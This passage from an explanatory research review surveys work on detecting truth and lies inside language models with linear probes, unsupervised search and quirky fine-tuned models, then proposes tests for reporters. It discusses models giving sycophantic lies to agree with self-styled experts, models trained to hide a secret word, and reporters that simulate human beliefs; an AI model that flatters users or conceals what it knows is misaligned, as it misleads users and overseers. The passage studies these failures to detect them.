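| City is not in country | −0.63 |
| Spanish word means English word | 0.95 |
| Spanish word does not mean English word | −0.89 |

The sign flips because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe that detected probability would therefore fail on negated statements. But probes fitted on both affirmative and negated city statements classified negated translations with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 in the two larger models. Garg found that a classifier given only the wording scored 0.50 on the same transfer, which is chance. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. Those probes did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability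 conflict.

Other transfers were poor. A probe fitted on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, getting nearly all of them wrong, and 0.55 in the largest model. The wording classifier scored zero. The smaller model's probe may have learned something like "the first number is big", which tends to hold for true statements in the first set but false ones in the second. Fitting probes on both sets together largely removed the problem, and these probes were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish translations.

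Marks and Tegmark then added the direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the best direction scored 0.85 at making the model label false statements "TRUE", where 1 means it does so as confidently as for real truths. It scored 0.97 at the reverse, making the model label true statements false. One direction fitted only on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on these two tests, although it classified truth poorly. They could not fully explain this result, which weakens the case that the intervention acts on truth alone.

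They also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helped the model predict what came next, and it eventually learned to separate them linearly. If real models learn truth this way, they would group a mistake shared by otherwise reliable writers with the true statements.

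### Searching without labels

Human labels can bring human errors with them, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps:

1. Complete each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations, and subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the final word no longer separates them.
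3. Fit a linear probe that gives each completed statement a probability of being true, p⁺ or p⁻, and minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so this is essentially one case of a probe staying accurate while a model's answers got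 worse.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. The probe can instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are exactly zero. The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the practical result depends on which probe training finds.

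To test this, the researchers gave DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews, each with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 per cent, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. The researchers then replaced the random word with the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone supposedly copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, but they could have done so just by detecting whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

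A third experiment avoids that alternative. In the examples, Alice always gave a wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, and she then gave no answer for the test text. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a method meant to keep the search from picking out prominent but irrelevant features. Adding more logical conditions seems less promising, because a person's beliefs can also be consistent, so a human simulator would satisfy the conditions just as well as an honest reporter.

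### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, returned to using labels, but only in cases where people could trust them. They fine-tuned eight models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". For example, when the prompt contains "Bob", a model trained on addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 31 + 22 = 53 and accepts 31 + 22 = 63.

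They fitted probes on Alice's examples, tested them on Bob's, and measured the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. They reported how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained and tested on Alice's examples. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. When fitted only on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

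Probes on middle layers usually still gave the right answer, while probes on late layers sometimes switched to whatever the model was about to output. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 per cent in the easy-to-hard test. Because it needs no labels, it is meant to work when fitted on all the examples, but it recovered only 15 per cent when the researchers did this.

The result is encouraging for ELK, but the design made the probes' task easier. Each model still had to answer correctly for Alice, so training encouraged it to keep the right answer available. Bob is also a poor stand-in for a human simulator, because no human observer would sincerely believe his sums. On Alice's examples, the true answer is the same as an informed person's answer, so the probes could have learned either.

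### Truth probes in newer models

Truth directions have held up fairly well in larger models when the new statements resemble those used to fit the direction. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations, and applied it unchanged to new statements in 15 fine-tuned models. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. However, a threshold that accepted 1 per cent of false statements typically accepted only half of the true ones.

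In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model dropped its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, but training only on ordinary facts doesn't find it.

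Sycophancy is the failure closest to a human simulator, since the model's answer follows what a person thinks. Chat training may make it harder to detect. Probes fitted on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected it with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model but 0.62 in the chat version. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering Gemma 3 towards truth improved its accuracy without making it less sycophantic. A direction that detects lies may also not be one the model uses. In Ying and colleagues' steering test, on a smaller Llama model, the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the narrower ones slightly increased it.

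Probes can also do poorly on statements harder than the ones they were trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities. It scored 0.57 on statements with five cities, while a probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also did much worse on arithmetic with two or three.

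The two studies made questions hard in different ways, which may explain why this result differs from the 75 per cent that Mallen and colleagues recovered on hard questions. Mallen and colleagues mostly used bigger numbers, less populous cities or examples that were difficult for other models, while Poulis and colleagues added steps to the calculation. An unfamiliar way of robbing the SmartVault is probably closer to the second case. However, Poulis and colleagues studied models of at most 9 billion parameters and did not check whether the models could answer the questions themselves, so in some cases there may have been no answer to read.

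Wording also affects how well probes can separate true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues added typos to statements, changed their word order or translated them into French and Spanish. In ten models, the separation got worse as the text grew less like ordinary training text. They refitted the probes on the altered statements, so the decline can't be due to probes fitted only to the original wording.

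### When a character believes something false

Role-play can separate a model's representation of truth from a particular person's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and compared falsehoods each character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

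Fine-tuning the model to speak as the character raised the score of the falsehoods the character believes by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where the average falsehood scores 0 and the average truth scores 1. The role mostly changed what the model said. But the character's beliefs did have some effect on the scores. With both prompting and fine-tuning, role-play favoured the falsehoods the character believes over those it rejects, for all 15 characters.

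The figures also imply that the believed falsehoods scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, more than a third of the way from false to true. The model may be less certain that old scientific theories are false than that plain nonsense is, or the probe may respond partly to how many people have asserted a claim.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who deny basic facts. They collected 8,916 answers and tested eight earlier probes. Comparing a flat-earther's answers with an ordinary assistant's would let a probe succeed by recognising the prompt, so they also placed true and false answers under the same character prompt. Many of the probes then failed. Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it.

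| What a probe might track | How the test sets it against truth |
| --- | --- |
| Probable text | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more likely |
| A character's belief | The prompt states that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so |
| Obedience | The prompt asks for square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after being trained on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with instructions. A simple probe can therefore distinguish truth from Nora's opinion if it is trained on suitable data.

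Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and they discard questions that the assistant gets wrong. On the remaining questions, the truth, the assistant's view and the view of any well-informed person are the same. The results therefore don't show that the probe can distinguish truth from what everybody believes, and more examples of this kind would not help.

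### Testing with a fact nobody can check

A test that went further would need four things:

- Evidence, apart from the model's answers, that it has the fact. For instance, it might make accurate predictions that depend on it.
- A record of what well-informed people would conclude from the same observations, which has to differ from the fact.
- Training labels only for cases that people can judge at the time.
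- Some way to score the reporter afterwards.

Taken literally, the last requirement rules out any fact that cannot be checked. Mallen and colleagues make the same point about questions that human experts cannot answer, where there is no ground truth to measure progress against. Researchers therefore have to use proxies.

One way to test whether a probe finds what a model knows, rather than what people would say, is "sandwiching", in which people who know less than the model supply the labels and experts score the result. But language models are trained on experts' writing, so the probe may have found the model's prediction of what an expert would say. Another way is to train a model to hide a secret and then try to recover it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a word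 that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. They recovered the word with sparse autoencoders and a method that translates activations into likely tokens. However, the secret was an ordinary word that the researchers already knew.

Mallen and colleagues describe a benchmark by Roger and colleagues that is closer to the SmartVault case because it involves tampered measurements. The benchmark trains a model on several measurements that stand in for an outcome. Researchers fit the reporter only on cases where the measurements are right, then test it on cases where they are wrong. Here too, the benchmark's designers created the tampering and know which cases contain it.

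Researchers could remove that limitation by recording a reporter's answers about quantities that nobody has measured and checking them later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. RumiFold's untested prediction about the protein DORIP1 could be one test item. Researchers would need many such items, and they would also need to record experts' own guesses, because answers that matched those guesses would provide no new information.

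Astronomers already had the concept of a planet before they discovered Neptune. To test an unfamiliar concept as well, researchers could train a model on text written before a discovery, together with raw data from which the discovery follows. Suppose every writer blames an epidemic on bad air, but the records of who fell ill fit contagion much better. Researchers would first confirm that the model's forecasts of new cases follow contact between people. They would then fit a reporter on questions the writers could have answered correctly, and ask it whether clean air would have protected someone who nursed the sick. A "yes" would mean the reporter was simulating the writers, while a "no" would be evidence that it had read something from the model that nobody in the training text believed.
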